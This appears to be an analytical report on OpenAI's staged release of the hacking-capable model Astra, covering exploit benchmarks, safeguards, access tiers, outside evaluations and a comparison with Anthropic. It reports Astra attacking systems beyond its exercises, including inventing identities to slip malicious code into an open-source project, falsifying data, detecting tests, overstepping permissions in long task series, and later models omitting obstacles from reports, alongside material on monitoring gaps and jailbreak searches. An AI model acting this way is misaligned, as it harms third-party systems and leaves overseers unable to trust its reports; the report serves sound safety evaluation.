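The perfect score on ExploitBench probably overstates Astra's ability, because the flaws are old enough to have appeared in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only between June and August. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, and it also found and used two zero-day flaws. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since ExploitBench gives partial credit and combines five attempts. But the new test is much better evidence of what Astra can do with unfamiliar software.

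#### Attacks on a real browser and operating system

OpenAI's staff also ran tests that matched the definition of Critical more closely. They gave Astra a target's source code, some common research tools and a goal, then supervised the work without contributing ideas. The scaffold was the standard version of Codex, with web access and up to 64 subagents.

Astra took 29 hours to build an attack that ran code outside a browser's protective sandbox. The staff then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

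These results came from a scaffold that OpenAI's customers also use. Astra passed the threshold without a better scaffold, so any argument for releasing the model had to depend on its safeguards.

The evidence falls slightly short of the definition of Critical, which requires success against "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI describes two in detail. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. But OpenAI was right to apply the stricter rating, because rating a Critical model as High could have given the public a tool for breaking into critical systems. If Astra was really only High, the mistake wasted a few weeks and caused users some inconvenience.

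### What the public could and could not do

OpenAI released Astra widely but staged access to its advanced hacking functions. Android Central reports that most people received a version that could review code for security problems and write patches, but would not write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw. OpenAI gave a small group of alpha testers access for advanced hacking work and planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity.

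In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with Daybreak Blue access, compared with 2.4% without it. For red-team work, access raised completion from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of arbitrary hacking requests in a separate test.

Both groups use the same weights, so almost all of the difference in how OpenAI treats them depends on knowing who is asking. This makes a defender's account very valuable to a thief. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security and treats those who don't as ordinary users.

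A customer's scaffold can also weaken OpenAI's monitoring of Astra for misbehaviour. Some scaffolds send each request separately, with nothing linking it to the previous one. OpenAI still checks these requests and can raise an alert, but it cannot assemble them into a complete record of the agent's work or pause the agent automatically. A customer can therefore disable the automatic pause unintentionally, through a harmless engineering choice.

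### What outside testers found

Irregular's results support the claim that Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor. Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges, and it solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, while its predecessor solved six. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra, although both models had the same price per token. Both changes would help an attacker with a fixed budget.

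AISI tested whether Astra would attack systems without permission. It placed the model in simulated hacking exercises where the internet seemed to be available by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some cases it invented identities and made useful contributions to an open-source project so that the maintainers would later accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went beyond the exercise in 2 of 500 runs.

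Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated message. Many scaffolds send these messages to keep an unattended agent working, so an agent may treat a routine prompt to continue as approval. AISI warns that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and that it might behave better in a real system.

The results of OpenAI's own test had been more reassuring. The test imitated the break-in at Hugging Face by giving agents nearly impossible tasks and a shortcut through someone else's server. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The two results are compatible if Astra has learned to avoid one kind of trespass but not another that looks different. On September 9 OpenAI added a note to the card, warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

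Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same difficulty. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But across Apollo's tests, it mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo had three days for the work and did not regard the low falsification rate as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

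OpenAI tested its defences against misuse extensively. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack. The search found new ways to get the model's help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming companies found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak, which give more weight to methods that work for many requests and leave the model's skill intact. Anthropic's testers had also found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but a narrower technique caused the model's suspension.

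### A new scaffold for the same model

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI judged Astra to be below High, so it still relied on the argument that the model lacks the ability.

One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), which put it below OpenAI's indicative threshold by at most nine bugs. A scaffold that added 10 points, the upper end of the usual gain on coding tasks, would let Astra solve about four more. This suggests that the margin was thin, though OpenAI also considered other tests, including small training projects, and did not base its rating on any single score.

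On September 29 OpenAI added an appendix about "dots" to the card. Dots are always-on agents powered by Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, does recurring work, follows up by email, text message or Slack, and can pass tasks to subagents. The appendix is a rare public example of a developer reassessing an unchanged model in a new scaffold.

| Area | What OpenAI did for dots | Result |
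|---|---|---|
| Hijacking by email | Sent 16,600 malicious emails among harmless ones | No attack succeeded |
| Obeying warnings | Repeated the test with simulated deadlines from 4 minutes to a year | Astra got around warnings in 15% to 17% of runs, about as often as before |
| Realistic office work | Repeated the test with the new scaffold | Severe misbehaviour in 0.84% of runs, similar to Codex |
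| Permissions that change during a task | Wrote a new test | Passed 45 of 49 cases |
| Long series of tasks | Wrote a new test | Moderate oversteps in 8.6% of 7-task series and 19.7% of 12-task series |
| Misuse safeguards | Compared the two scaffolds | Blocked 92% of exploit and red-team requests in both |
| Ability in biology and hacking | Kept Astra's ratings | No new test |
| Ability in AI self-improvement | No entry in the appendix | No new test |

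The work on behaviour was thorough. People also attacked dots by posing as colleagues or online services, and OpenAI used what they found to change the rules on when a dot must ask for confirmation. These rules are part of the scaffold, so a customer who builds a similar always-on agent from Astra has to write their own, and OpenAI's results don't apply to that agent.

The results for long series of tasks are the most worrying. If the risk of an overstep were the same for every task, going from 7 tasks to 12 would raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14%. The observed rate was 19.7%, which suggests that the risk per task grows as the series gets longer, perhaps because the agent carries over information or permissions from earlier tasks. None of the oversteps was severe, and OpenAI deliberately made the limits hard to infer, but a dot that works for months will handle far more than 12 tasks.

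Leaving out new hacking tests was reasonable, because Astra already had the highest rating and the safeguards to match. The same argument doesn't cover biology, where Astra was one level below Critical, or self-improvement, where it was below High. A better scaffold could in principle have moved it past either threshold. Self-improvement is the more important omission, because a persistent agent that directs subagents looks much more like a research engineer than a model answering one request at a time does.

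OpenAI can answer that dots rely on existing abilities, and that its staff had already tested Astra in Codex with many subagents. This makes a large jump unlikely, but rerunning the 41 bugs with the new scaffold would have been an easy way to check.

### GPT-6.2 and the self-improvement threshold

Seven weeks later the rating changed, this time with new models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The new Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach High for self-improvement. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates both models Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry, while Sol remains below High for self-improvement.

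The argument that OpenAI's best public model was not capable enough to matter for self-improvement therefore held for 75 days. A developer that reassessed its models only every six months could have missed the change. OpenAI caught it because it assesses each new model before release.

Critical hacking ability also spread quickly to a cheaper product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. GPT-6 Sol was below Critical when it came out on September 22, but GPT-6.2 Sol reached that level eight weeks later. Safeguards designed for the company's most advanced model therefore had to work for a product with a much broader purpose.

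*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's summary, in which both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. They also resisted jailbreaks less well, and OpenAI adjusted what they refuse after noticing this. The new Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with openly admitting the High rating, but expects that its extra monitoring would not be enough when it mattered most. He also argues that similar alignment scores may mean alignment has got worse, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether alignment got worse or stayed the same.

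An outside biology test led OpenAI to improve GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its classifiers switched off, rarely refused to help evade the safety screening of biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably have been protected without the update, but by one layer instead of two. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. This schedule left enough time to correct the refusals but would have left little time to fix a deeper problem.

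### Comparing the two releases

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First announcement | April 7, with Mythos Preview | August 7, with a warning about Astra |
| First outside users of the advanced hacking functions | More than 40 partners | A small group of alpha testers |
| General release | June 9, after 63 days | September 3, after 27 days |
| What the public received | A newer model of the same class, with a weaker model answering flagged requests | The same model, with advanced hacking refused |
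| What followed | Suspension from June 12 to July 1 | Always-on agents on September 29 and stronger models on November 17 |

Anthropic's partners had 63 days to work with a strong model before the public got a comparable one. OpenAI's 27 days mostly gave companies advance notice. Those that read the August announcement could speed up their patching, but only the testers could use the new model to do it.

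Even 63 days is a short time to fix some flaws. When OpenAI published the system card, it was still reporting the two zero-days that Astra had found in V8 to the software's maintainers. Of the 22 flaws in Sandbox Bench, 21 were also zero-days, which OpenAI was keeping confidential during the same process. A head start helps only if the maintainers write a patch and users install it before attackers find the flaw.

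The two releases also left out different people. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source library, for example, could not use Mythos Preview in April and May unless a partner included her, although a partner that relied on her library might have found and reported its flaws. In September she could use Astra to review and patch her code from the first day, but could not ask it to check whether a flaw was exploitable. OpenAI's approach gives weaker help to more people, which suits the many small projects that no list of partners would cover, while Anthropic's gives more powerful help to organisations whose software may have millions of users.

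OpenAI's method also exposes the safeguards to the public from the first day, which is risky if they fail. Anthropic only postponed that risk, as the suspension in June showed.

#### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI quickly caught up with at least part of Mythos Preview's ability. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's longest narrow hacking tasks, and METR was already testing its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, so Mythos Preview's lead on those tasks lasted three months at most. The tasks were too easy to show which model was better at harder work.

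Open-weight models matter more for defenders. If they trail by three to eight months, one comparable to Mythos Preview would arrive between July and December 2026, and one comparable to Astra between December 2026 and May 2027. But those lags predate the jump that Epoch AI found. If open models stay on the old trend for exploiting flaws, they would need about seven more months, so a match for Mythos Preview might not arrive until between February and July 2027. Defenders' most useful head start could therefore be several times longer than the 63 days that Anthropic controlled.

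### What nobody can tell from these two cases

The dates, test results and restrictions are well documented. They show that two competing companies were willing to delay or limit a profitable product, and that outsiders found problems the developers had not yet fixed, but they don't establish how many attacks the delays prevented.

The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, the month of Astra's release. The attackers used open models and resold access, and the rise might have happened without Astra. It might also have been larger if OpenAI had released the hacking functions to everyone. Nobody can observe either alternative, so the rise does not prove that OpenAI's safeguards failed.

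Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't solve this, because the models had different abilities, the releases were three months apart, and attackers had better scaffolds and open models in September than in June. Any of these could matter more than whether a company released the model in stages or released its functions in stages.

A developer could get better evidence by building a comparison into the release. Suppose 200 organisations qualify for early access and there is room for 100. The developer could choose 100 of them at random, then count how many serious flaws remain unpatched in each group after two months. If the group with early access has far fewer, the head start probably caused the difference.

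The comparison would still underestimate the benefit, because when an organisation in the early group fixes a shared library, the other group gets the patch too. Break-ins would also be too rare to compare. If 5% of organisations normally suffered one in two months and early access halved the risk, the developer would expect about five in one group and two or three in the other, a difference chance could easily produce. Unpatched flaws are far more common, so they are the better measure, even though defenders ultimately care about break-ins.
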